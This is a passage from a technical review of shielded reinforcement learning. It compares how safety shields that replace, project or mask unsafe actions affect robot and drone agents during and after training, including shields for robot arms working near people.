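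The size of the speeding penalty may explain why the intervention penalty ended reliance on the shield in 3D but not in 2D. Agents trained with the shield alone averaged 2 points in 2D and −33 in 3D when tested with the shield on and both penalties counted. Only the speeding penalty is large enough to produce a score of −33, so the 3D shield evidently let the craft exceed the speed limit at times. If it did the same in training, the 3D agents trained with the intervention penalty would also have received the speeding penalty, and would have had a much stronger reason to slow down.

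### Why the penalty-only agents came out on top

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents train best without a shield, with a penalty for violations. They compared how well and how consistently agents perform without a shield, and how quickly they learn. The penalty-only agents were among the best in nearly every experiment. Training with a shield and an intervention penalty often did better with PPO, but it did worse with SAC and sometimes left agents dependent on the shield. The researchers recommend this method when training itself has to be safe, because penalty-only agents learn the safety rules by violating them during training.

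The results for SAC deserve less weight. Its agents almost never docked, with or without a shield, and Hamilton and colleagues say that the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind. A success rate already near zero can hardly fall, so these results are weak evidence for the study's conclusion that SAC is less prone to reliance on the shield.

The simple penalty did so well partly because Hamilton and colleagues tested it fairly. They found biased baselines in earlier work, and they also criticise studies that report only one training run, since researchers can then pick a lucky one. In their own experiments, which avoided these faults, the reward mattered more than the shield.

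### SAILR: training agents to work without the shield

A shield can also be part of a training method whose goal is an agent that no longer needs it. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, propose such a method, called SAILR. It starts from a backup policy μ that is known to be safe from the starting position. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated risk of ending in an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy then takes over. The shield computes how much riskier the agent's action is than the backup's:

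A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ)

If A exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy takes control. Because the shield compares the two risks, it does not block every action in a state where the backup policy is also risky.

SAILR also changes what the agent learns from an intervention. The backup policy steers the real robot to safety, but the training data record the run as ending at that moment with a reward of −1. The agent therefore can't benefit from a corrected action, whereas it can when Hamilton and colleagues train with the shield alone.

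Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the finished agent when it runs without the shield. Let P be the probability that the best policy would trigger the shield, and ε the amount by which the trained agent falls short of the best possible result in the modified task. Then

lost reward ≤ 2P ÷ (1 − γ) + ε

risk ≤ Q(start, μ) + (σ + η) ÷ (1 − γ) + ε

where σ allows for errors in the risk estimate. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no policy can earn more than 1 ÷ (1 − γ) in total. If the best policy would trigger the shield in 1% of cases, the agent therefore loses at most 2% of that maximum, plus ε.

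The safety bound is harder to use. With γ = 0.99, the maximum reward is 100, so an agent that falls 1% short of it has an ε of 1. The bound then allows a risk of 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The proof shows that safety carries over if training is almost perfect, but how well it carries over in practice has to be tested by experiment.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One earned reward for moving fast around a circle but had to stay in an area narrower than the circle. The other, a running robot called the half-cheetah, had to keep one body part within a range of heights. During training, SAILR's agents broke these limits far less often than agents trained with standard methods that weigh reward against safety. For the half-cheetah, the difference was orders of magnitude. Without the shield, SAILR's half-cheetah agents performed about as well as those trained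 with a leading alternative.

One of the half-cheetah shields used a simple prediction of the body part's height after the next action. Agents trained with it never broke the rule during training, but they were consistently unsafe without the shield. Agents trained with a shield that looked several steps ahead were safe. Wagener and colleagues think the simple shield sometimes left the robot in states where the shield would block every action. An agent can then do best by collecting reward on the way into such a state and accepting the −1 at the end.

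### The on/off test in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments confirm that agents trained with a shield alone become unsafe without it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random environments. Their shield makes the smallest change to a proposed action needed to satisfy a barrier constraint. Their safety reward penalizes proposed actions that break the constraint or differ from the corrected action.

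| Training | Success, shield on | Success, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no shield | – | 51.4% |
| Shield alone | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward alone | – | 91.9% |
| Shield and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Agents trained with the shield alone did worse without it than agents that had never had one. This is clearer evidence of learned reliance than the docking results. The penalty here is also substantial, because the safety reward has a weight of 100, while reaching the goal earns 1 point.

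Almost all of the agent's success when it runs without the shield comes from the safety reward, since adding the shield in training raises the success rate by less than one percentage point. When random disturbances push the robot around, adding the shield raises it by about four points, from 87.6% to 91.7%. The shield also prevents collisions during training.

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both the shield and the safety reward, then ran the real robot without the shield. It steered around obstacles when its commands would have driven it into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a robot trained without these additions stumbled. These were demonstrations without failure rates to compare.

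Removing the shield after training is harder when robots share a space. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots to cross paths among four obstacles. They wanted to drop the shield after training because it needs every robot's position and intended action. For twenty robots, it takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available. SAC agents trained with the shield alone collided in 98.3% of runs without it.

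Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. First, a reckless proposed action that the shield corrects can receive as much reward as a careful one, as Alshiekh and colleagues had warned. Second, the shield keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain no examples of how to get out of one.

Their method addresses both problems. It trains the agent on the actions that the shield executed, using implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm designed to learn from stored data. It also generates near-collision situations, computes the shield's response to each, and trains the agent to imitate that response, so the robots never have to enter those situations. The next table shows how often the agents collided without the shield in teams of three and in teams of sixteen, a size they had never trained for.

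| Algorithm | Imitates shield near collisions | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | No | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC | Yes | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL | Yes | 0% | 7.0% |

Learning from executed actions removes most collisions in small teams, whereas corrected actions failed under PPO. In crowds, only the imitation step helps. In all the settings they trained for, agents that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 runs. With three robots and four obstacles, about 93% reached their goals, slightly fewer than the 95% under the shield itself. In 17 of 18 flights with up to five small drones and no shield, every drone reached its goal without contact.

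Gadipudi and colleagues also tried the safety reward from *CBF-RL*. It worked about as well as their own method for a single robot. With three robots that had realistic momentum, it led to collisions in 23% to 67% of runs, and with four obstacles few robots reached their goals even with the shield on. In a crowd every route passes close to something, so a penalty for getting close discourages the robot from moving at all. Gadipudi and colleagues rebuilt the method on SAC, whereas *CBF-RL* used PPO, which may explain some of the difference.

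### When the shield stays on

Depending on the shield is a problem only if the shield might be removed. In 2D docking, agents trained with a penalty for interventions and a shield that makes the smallest correction needed docked in 93% to 95% of runs with the shield on, after about 500 steps. Penalty-only agents flying without a shield docked in 68% to 93% of runs and needed 700 to 770 steps. The shielded agents were faster because they could fly close to the limit and rely on the shield to keep them within it. With the shield off, the same agents broke the limit more than 150 times per run.

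Some researchers now encourage this kind of cooperation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of competing robots, uses the same shield during and after training so that the agent learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a shield and an agent together, reports that rewards fell when the agent's training left out the effects of the shield's corrections, because the agent had not adapted to them. Agents in these studies do best under the conditions they trained in, including the shield if they trained with one.

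## Replace, mask or adjust: three ways of correcting an action compared

A shield's designer must decide what the agent does instead of an unsafe action, what the learning algorithm records about it, and whether the shield is in place during training. Each decision can change how much reward the agent loses. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on the same two simulated tasks with the same set of safe states, so the differences in results come mostly from how each method corrects the agent.

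### What the agent proposes and what it does

Suppose an agent can push with a force between −3 and 3, but only forces between −1 and 1 are currently safe. The table shows the force each method applies for each of three proposals.

| Method | Proposal 0.9 | Proposal 1.5 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0.9 | anything from −1 to 1 | anything from −1 to 1 |
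| Replacement with a fixed fallback, here 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Masking | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

A continuous range has no list of options from which a mask could remove the unsafe ones. Krasowski and colleagues therefore proposed squeezing the whole range into the safe one:

executed action = lowest safe action + (proposal − lowest possible action) · (safe width ÷ full width)

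This changes even safe proposals, as the first column shows. It also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. If forces from −1 to 2 were safe, the method could use only those from −1 to 1, leaving a third of the safe range unused.

With replacement and projection, the designer also has to choose what the learning algorithm records. In docking experiments, Hamilton and colleagues tried recording the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty for the intervention, and the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues add a fourth option, recording both the penalized proposal and the executed action. If the agent proposes action 3 and the shield executes action 1 instead, a reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1 mean that the algorithm stores both (3, 0.4) and (1, 0.5).

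### Results on a simulated drone

One task was to balance a pendulum. The other was to keep a drone, which could move only in a vertical plane, hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. Krasowski and colleagues trained each combination ten times with five learning algorithms. These included PPO, with either continuous or discrete actions, and SAC, both of which the docking study also used. They also included TD3, which learns from stored experience like SAC but always outputs the action it estimates to be best.

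On the pendulum, nearly every combination ended with the same reward and no interventions. The drone task was harder, and the methods' results differed. The next table gives the average reward in tests after training, with the intervention rate in brackets. Rewards are negative, so closer to zero is better. The algorithms recorded the agent's proposals without a penalty, and replacement used random safe actions.

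| Algorithm | No shield | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and intervened on 5% of steps, while projection scored −0.20 and intervened on 52%. Masking has no comparable intervention rate because Krasowski and colleagues measured the size of the safe range rather than how often the agent would have left it.

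Replacement was best on average but not with every algorithm: projection beat it for PPO with continuous actions, and masking beat it for TD3.

The unshielded agents with continuous actions are a poor baseline because they had violation rates of 94% to 96% and earned very little reward, so any shield looks like an improvement. PPO with discrete actions gives a fairer comparison, since its unshielded agents performed well and broke no rules in the tests. The performance gap between its shielded and unshielded agents is 0.02 for replacement, 0.14 for masking and 0.23 for projection. The standard deviations are 0.03 without a shield and between 0.14 and 0.16 with one. The gap for replacement is therefore too small to count as a loss, but the one for projection is probably real.

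During training, shielded agents started with higher rewards than unshielded ones and learned about as fast or faster. Krasowski and colleagues think this is partly because a shielded agent has fewer actions to explore. They also report that a lower intervention rate often came with a higher reward.

They found two practical problems with projection. The nearest safe action usually lies on the edge of what is safe, which often leaves the drone with few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, there may be hardly any left. Small numerical errors can then make the calculation fail, so the shield still needs a fallback action.

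The hovering task may favour replacement because the target is in the middle of the safe set, so moving away from the edge also helps the drone reach it. In a task where the best route runs close to a limit, a random safe action could be much more disruptive. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy management in which a fixed fallback worked better than random replacement.

### The penalty helped some algorithms more than others

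Under both replacement and projection, agents trained with an intervention penalty earned the most reward and needed the fewest corrections, averaged over all five algorithms. The training record can matter a lot, as it did for PPO with continuous actions and random replacement.

| What the algorithm recorded | Reward | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | −0.39 | 23% |
| Proposal with penalty | −0.28 | 10% |
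| Executed action | −0.43 | 86% |
| Penalized proposal and executed action | −0.36 | 41% |

Recording executed actions failed with PPO here, as it had in docking. TD3 and SAC can also learn from actions that their current policy did not choose, and under replacement, which action was recorded hardly affected their rewards, which ranged from −0.21 to −0.18 for TD3 and from −0.16 to −0.15 for SAC.

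The penalty also did little for TD3 and SAC. In the final tests it mostly helped PPO, and it cut projection's intervention rate from 46% to 2% for PPO agents with discrete actions. Krasowski and colleagues still recommend the penalty, but warn that it may need careful tuning or fail completely in other environments.

### Action aliasing: when different mistakes look the same

In the example above, projection turns proposals of 1.5 and 3 into the same action. The agent gets the same reward and ends up in the same state either way, so it can't learn from the outcome that 1.5 was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing and analyse how it weakens learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

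Suppose the best force is 0.8 and the reward is −(executed force − 0.8)². The next table shows the reward without a penalty, with a constant penalty of 0.1 per intervention, and with a penalty of 0.1 times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions.

| Proposal | Executed | No penalty | Constant penalty | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.065 |
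| 3 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.44 |

Many learning algorithms improve a policy by estimating which small change to an action would increase the reward. Without a penalty, an agent that proposes 3 gets no more reward for moving to 2.9 or even to 1.5. A constant penalty makes safe proposals better than unsafe ones, but it is the same for 1.5 as for 3. The distance penalty shrinks as the proposal moves closer to the safe range, so every step in that direction increases the reward.

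When actions have more than one dimension, the agent loses only part of the signal. If a drone's proposed action lies beyond a flat edge of the safe range, the agent can still learn whether to move along the edge, but not how far the proposal is from it. At a corner, where several limits meet, the agent learns even less because projection sends proposals from many directions to the same point.

Aliasing alone cannot explain why projection did worse than replacement in the drone benchmark, because random replacement also gives all unsafe proposals in a given state the same expected result. The difference may be in how much the agent loses when it is corrected. In the example, a random force between −1 and 1 earns −0.97 on average, whereas projection earns −0.04. An agent under random replacement therefore has a much stronger incentive to learn the safe actions.

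### Putting the shield inside the policy

The designer can treat a projection shield as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm learns only from its effects, or build it into the policy as a final layer, so that the algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. In the example, though, this calculation gives exactly zero for any proposal above 1, because small changes to the proposal don't change the executed action.

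With the shield outside the policy, the algorithm relies on a critic, a second neural network that learns to predict the future reward of each action. A perfect critic would also predict the same reward for 1.5 and 3, but Markgraf and colleagues argue that a real critic's small errors can leave enough of a slope for learning to continue. They prove that the best possible result is the same for both designs, so any difference comes from how well the agent learns.

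Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on a pendulum, a hovering drone, a point-shaped robot that had to get past obstacles to reach a goal, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. The building's controller had to save on electricity while keeping the temperature near a target and always between 18 and 24 °C. They trained each version seven times.

They also tried three remedies for aliasing. With the shield outside the policy, they subtracted a distance penalty from the reward. With the shield inside, they either added the distance directly to the training loss or trained an extra critic to predict future penalties. They tested each remedy at four strengths. The table gives the average total reward for TD3 at the best strength for each remedy.

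| Task | Outside, no remedy | Outside, distance penalty | Inside, no remedy | Inside, better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Robot with obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the shield inside the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and some training runs never settled on a good policy. In the study's statistical tests, at least one remedy for the inside design always did as well as or better than the outside design with a penalty. But the comparison favors the remedies, because the last column shows the best of eight versions and the first shows the only one. Training with the shield inside the policy also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long.

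The extra critic worked better on the pendulum, the drone and the building, where good actions often lie well inside the safe range. The simpler method, adding the distance directly, can push a proposed action only to the edge of that range. It worked better on the robot, where reaching the edge was enough because the shortest route passes close to the obstacles.

Markgraf and colleagues also trained agents with A2C, which, like PPO, varies its actions at random. They prove that A2C agents learn identically under the two designs. The penalty helped most on the pendulum, where A2C with no remedy scored −177 and needed 170 corrections per run. The best-performing penalty raised the score to −25 and cut corrections to fewer than one per run.

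A penalty can also reduce corrections while making the agent worse at its task. For TD3 in the building, a medium-strength penalty cut corrections from 17 per run to zero, but the total reward fell from −16.1 to −23.1. For A2C on the obstacle course, stronger penalties raised corrections from 57 to 100 per run and lowered the reward from −19 to −50. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the trouble on the obstacle course to the difficulty of weighing safety against progress towards the goal.

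All the agents in these comparisons had shields, so the results show which shielded agent does best, but not how much reward any of them loses compared with an unshielded one.

### Shielding from the start or only at the end

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the timing of the shield matters. One group of agents trained with a shield that offered them only safe actions. The other trained without a shield, and the shield corrected their actions only after training.

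The five simulated systems were a random walk, a bouncing ball, a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. Each gave the agent only two or three actions, such as switching the pump on or off. To build the shields, Brorholt and colleagues divided each system's states into small regions and simulated a few starting points in each region to see where every action could lead. A dangerous outcome could lie between the sampled points, so this method does not prove that a shield is safe. But with enough samples, a shielded agent acting at random broke no rule in a million runs with the bouncing ball. Building that shield took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for a method that guarantees safety.

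Agents that trained with the shield did better overall than those given it only after training. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may build its whole strategy on actions that the shield will later forbid. Unshielded agents had the lowest costs when the penalty for violations was small, but they broke the rules. Larger penalties made them safer but did not rule out violations.

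In the car-following experiment, the agent had to stay as close as possible to the car in front without crashing, and a lower cost means it did this better. For a shield added after training, Brorholt and colleagues tried four ways of choosing when several actions were safe.

| Shield | How it chose among safe actions | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | At random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
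| After training | To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| After training | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| After training | By the agent's own ranking | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| During training | The agent chose | 6,912 | – |

Training with the shield cut the cost by 39% compared with random choice. The best way of choosing after training cut it by only 5%, with 29% more interventions. Minimising interventions reduced their number but slightly raised the cost.

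Choosing the safe action that the agent ranks highest is the same as masking its options after training, so it allows a cleaner comparison of masking during and after training. This agent still had a cost of 11,493, so masking alone did not produce the saving; the agent had to learn with the mask in place.

These agents had trained with a fairly small penalty of 10 for each violation, and a larger one might have prepared them better for the shield. But Brorholt and colleagues saw the same general pattern with penalties from 0 to 1,000 in their tests on all five systems.

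### A risk budget instead of a ban

A shield that is active from the start normally needs a model of the environment. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) propose one that instead learns what it needs during training. It sets a limit on the agent's expected harm and trains a critic to estimate the lowest expected harm that could follow each action. If the agent's policy would exceed the limit, the shield substitutes the safest known action just often enough to stay within it. For example, if the policy's expected harm is 0.8, the safest action's is 0.2, and the limit is 0.5, the shield substitutes the safest action half of the time.

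Adjusting the probabilities of actions can preserve reward that a ban would lose. In an example with a budget of 0.5, the best policy takes each of two actions half of the time, for an average reward of 0.5, whereas a conventional shield would block one action completely. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a single run can exceed the budget even if the average does not.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that their method has significantly fewer cost violations than other methods on standard benchmarks, even early in training. Its limit on the expected cost depends on the critic's accuracy, so the limit is loosest when the critic has been trained on little data.

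### Choosing a design

The car-following result seems to contradict Reed and colleagues, whose satellites completed fewer tasks after training with a shield. The method of correction may explain the difference. Reed and colleagues replaced unsafe actions without a penalty, which gave their agents little reason to stop proposing them. An agent that trains with a mask cannot propose unsafe actions, and every reward it receives is for an action it chose. The satellites also had 35 actions and a far more complicated task, which could explain the difference too. Nobody has yet trained the same satellite with both methods to separate these explanations.

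Good evidence therefore supports masking from the start of training for systems with a few discrete actions, but even there it is not always best. In the drone benchmark, PPO with discrete actions did better with random replacement.

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues favour replacement with a fixed fallback and an intervention penalty, which was easy to build and among the best methods they tested. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable safety formula, such as a barrier function. A designer who uses projection should try several strengths of distance penalty and compare task performance as well as interventions, because the building controller needed no corrections and still did worse.

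Almost all of this evidence comes from small simulated control problems. One exception is a 2025 study by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, which Markgraf and colleagues cite. It confirmed on real quadrotors that agents trained with a distance penalty often do better than those trained with a constant penalty or none.

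## Robot arms near people: reducing the number of safety stops

Unlike the motion of a satellite or a hovering drone, the movements of a person working beside a robot arm can't be predicted with a physical model. The person may reach for a tool at any moment. To guarantee safety, the shield has to allow for every movement the person could make, so it often stops the arm for movements the person never makes.

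### Predicting where a person could reach

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe such a shield for an arm with six joints. The agent picks a new target position for the joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield checks the arm's motion every 4 milliseconds, up to fifty times per action:

1. It plans the next 4 milliseconds of the motion the agent asked for, followed by a failsafe manoeuvre that brakes the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
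2. It computes the person's reachable set, meaning all the space that any part of the body could occupy before the arm has stopped. The calculation starts from the measured position, adds the largest possible measurement error, and assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from a safety standard.
3. If the arm's path stays clear of the reachable set, the arm carries out the next 4 milliseconds. If not, it carries out the failsafe manoeuvre from the last successful check.

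The arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so it can never be moving when it touches someone. A person can still walk into the stopped arm, but the shield's definition of safety allows this.

The size of the reachable set depends on how hard the arm can brake. The joints turn at up to 2 radians per second, and a full stop takes about 0.23 seconds with the braking limits of the failsafe manoeuvre. A person's hand moving at 2 m/s covers 45 cm in that time. With the gentler limits of normal motion, stopping would take 1.1 seconds and the hand could travel more than two metres. Hard braking therefore lets the arm work much closer to people, but each stop is abrupt, and the arm then needs time to start moving again.

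### Little loss in simulation, a large one on a real arm

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using recorded movements of a person who walks up to a table and works there. When the targets were random, agents trained with and without the shield each reached about 65% of them. The unshielded agent hit the person in about 20% of runs. The shielded agent failed mostly because the person blocked the way to the target until time ran out, or walked into the stopped arm.

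Success rates don't show how much time is lost, because each run allowed 100 actions, or up to 20 seconds, and an arm could stop repeatedly and still succeed. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, measured the loss by running the same kind of shield on a real arm while a user stacked blocks, solved a puzzle or drove in screws within the arm's reach. The arm covered only 55.9% of the path it would have covered without a shield. It was repeating a fixed movement between two points, so a learning agent might have lost less by finding a clearer route.

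### Changing an action before it triggers a stop

The 2022 shield verifies only the next 4 milliseconds and the stop that would follow. It can therefore let the agent begin an action that it will have to interrupt halfway. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check the whole action, followed by a stop, before the robot begins it. If the robot and an obstacle could meet, one of two methods changes the action:

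- Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes the check or it reaches a maximum number of tries.
- Proactive projection draws a straight line from the robot's current position to where the checked motion would have ended, and moves the target back along the line until the way is clear. If the robot is already inside the space an obstacle could reach, it heads for the nearest point outside.

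If a method finds no acceptable action, the robot does something neutral, such as staying put. The original shield keeps running, so a poorly chosen replacement action cannot cause a collision.

Checking further ahead makes the prediction even more cautious. During a 200-millisecond action, a person moving at 2 m/s can get another 40 cm closer. People rarely move in the worst possible way, so the new methods change some actions that the shield alone would have let the robot finish.

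Thumm, Pelat and Althoff also tried to teach the agent to avoid stops. In one navigation task, an intervention penalty of 0.01 made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 led the agent to avoid triggering the shield even when that meant losing most of its reward. They then used constrained learning, which penalizes each stop and adjusts the penalty during training to keep the number of stops below a limit.

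They compared the methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. In one task the robot had to reach a target without entering hazards, and in the other it had to press the right button among moving obstacles. All shielded agents completed the first task without a violation. In the second, the only violations were wrong button presses. The shield did not cover these because a button can become the wrong one while the robot is touching it, so stopping does not guarantee safety.

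Projection greatly reduced the number of failsafe stops in both tasks. It earned slightly less reward than the shield alone, but more than constrained learning. Replacement reduced stops less, because random sampling often found no safe action. Constrained learning considerably reduced wrong button presses, which the shield could not prevent.

The other test was a simulated arm that had to move its gripper to a target near a moving person.

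| Added to the shield | Actions with a failsafe stop, after training | Reward compared with the shield alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | – |
| Proactive replacement | about 0.25% | No loss |
| Proactive projection | about 0.25% | Slight loss |
| Constrained learning | No policy combined few stops with high reward | – |

At these rates, a run of the maximum 400 actions would have ten stops with the shield alone and one with either new method. Replacement probably worked better here than in Safety Gym because an arm moving in three dimensions has more ways of avoiding one person than a wheeled robot has of avoiding many obstacles.

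The tenfold reduction applies only to failsafe stops. The intervention rate as defined earlier also includes every action that replacement or projection changed in advance. The study does not count those, so the total rate may have fallen much less, or even risen. The methods clearly exchange many abrupt stops for earlier, gentler corrections.

### Does the agent learn to keep away from people?

With the shield alone, failsafe stops fell from as much as 7.5% of actions early in training to 2.5% at the end. The agent may have learned to avoid people because stops delayed it, but the drop alone doesn't show this, since an untrained agent moves aimlessly and may meet the person more often as a result.

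Thumm and Althoff's 2022 study gives clearer evidence from an experiment in which the shortest path to the target led through the person. The shielded agent learned to move around the person and reach the target. The unshielded agent never learned the detour, and it hit the person in almost every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs during the second half. A collision ended the run, so this agent seldom had a chance to explore beyond the person. The shield helped because it let the agent make a bad move, wait and try another.

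In both studies, the agent adapts mainly by changing its route. It chooses where the arm should go, while a separate planner and the shield control how fast it gets there. The 2023 agent could learn only crude avoidance, since its inputs included the distance to the person's head but not the direction. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff also ran their agents on a real arm and showed in a video that replacement and projection moved it away from the person's reachable set and made its motion smoother, but they gave no counts.

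### Allowing contact that cannot injure

Another way to avoid stops is to relax the rule that the arm must be still before anyone can touch it. Thumm and colleagues designed the SARA shield, which lets the arm keep moving if a possible contact would carry too little energy to cause pain or injury. The energy limit depends on whether the arm could trap part of the body against a table or another part of the robot. For a sharp-edged gripper touching a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move freely and 0.02 joules if it could be trapped. The shield uses reachable sets to determine which limit applies, then slows the arm enough to stay within it.

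To compare shields, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks beside a stationary arm and simulated how the arm would have moved under each shield. The table shows how far an arm with a blunt gripper got along its path under each shield, as a share of how far it got without one.

| Shield | Progress | Proven safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
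| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment, as in the 2022 study | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit speed to 0.25 m/s only when someone is near | 64.5% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The two rules based on 0.25 m/s lack a proof because even a light arm can injure someone at that speed if it has a sharp edge.

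On the real arm, the SARA shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for the older shield. Both shields predict human movement the same way, so most of the older shield's performance loss came from how it responded to the prediction. A shield can plan for the worst case without losing much performance if the arm only has to slow down a little.

In collision tests with a force sensor, every measured force stayed within its limit. The proof assumes that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s and that people do not actively move into a harmful contact.

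### Brake on the path or swerve off it

Many robot arms learn by imitating human demonstrations, which usually contain no safety stops, so a shield can put an arm in situations missing from its training data. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested this on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from someone's hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Their shield only slows or stops the arm, without changing its planned path. They also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so that slowing or stopping the arm would not produce inputs unlike those in the demonstrations.

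The policies completed 80% of tasks with the braking shield and 79% without it, averaged over four sets of 30 runs. Every unshielded run broke a safety rule, and no shielded run did. The sorting task was also tested with a shield based on barrier functions, which pushes the arm away from the person. Success fell to 43%, compared with 80% for braking, because the arm often ended up in positions missing from the demonstrations and could not recover.

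Braking still takes time. Successful sorting runs lasted 32.6 seconds on average with a person present and 21.7 seconds without one. The shield accounts for only part of the difference, because the runs without a person always started from the same arrangement of blocks.

In simulation, Römer and colleagues also found a drop in success that comparing results with the shield's braking on and off would miss. The shield takes the policy's movements as joint commands, and the software that converts them is slightly inaccurate. Average success was 91% with the policy's usual controller and 70% with the conversion software running but braking disabled. With braking on, it was 69% or 72%, depending on the safety rule, so nearly all the loss came from the conversion.

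### A working factory line

The evidence closest to everyday use comes from an electric-motor factory in South Korea. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that inserted and soldered cables there without a safety fence. A laser scanner and a neural network monitored the area. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when someone came close and stopped when someone entered its working area.

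Kim and colleagues estimate that these slowdowns and stops added 9% to production time. A simpler rule, stopping whenever anything came within 20 cm of the table, would have added 23%. They calculated both figures by replaying sensor recordings from the production of ten motors.

The full run supports the lower estimate. The robot made 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 seconds. Its normal cycle without safety pauses was 159 seconds, so it ran about 8% slower, including any waiting for materials. But the monitor is an uncertified prototype that can fail to recognise a person, so the 9% figure doesn't show how much a monitor with a formal guarantee would slow the robot.

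### Noise and delay on real machines

A proof about a shield holds only if measurements and timing stay within the limits the proof assumes. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew small drones in a cage as stand-ins for spacecraft to see what happens on real hardware. The agent, which had trained without a shield, had to view 99 points on another spacecraft while a shield limited its distance and speed.

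In the first tests, the agent and shield worked with simulated positions, and a drone copied the resulting path. The shield often intervened to limit speed, so the agent flew a slightly tighter orbit and left some points uninspected, but it also saved fuel equivalent to a 10 m/s change in speed. In this agent's reward, 1 m/s of fuel counts as much as one inspected point, so the shield lowered the reward only if it caused the agent to miss more than ten points.

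Dunlap and colleagues also tested the shield with a controller that steered straight at the other spacecraft. When the shield used simulated positions, it kept the simulated craft at the required 10 metres, but the drone copying the craft sometimes crossed the limit because the shield wasn't using the drone's actual position. When the shield instead used the drone's position from motion-capture cameras, the simulated craft crossed the limit too, though it then hovered near the boundary and did not crash. In a separate test without the spacecraft shield, noisy measurements made the agent's thrust fluctuate rapidly and sent the drone towards the wall of the cage, where a second shield protecting the drones had to intervene.

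A shield can allow for such errors by enlarging the reachable set, but this makes the shield more restrictive. If a person can move at 1.6 m/s, a 0.1-second delay extends the set by 16 cm in every direction.

Replacing the worst-case assumption with a forecast saves time but weakens this protection. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's measured acceleration to predict their movement. In a simulation lasting just over four hours, an arm with a standard industrial speed limit completed 41 laps of its task. With the forecast and permission to deviate slightly from its path, the arm completed 789 laps but reached 93% of its waypoints rather than all of them.

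The real arm sometimes kept moving towards the person when they were already too close, because it could not reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest fixing this with a larger minimum distance, which would probably lose some of the speed gained.

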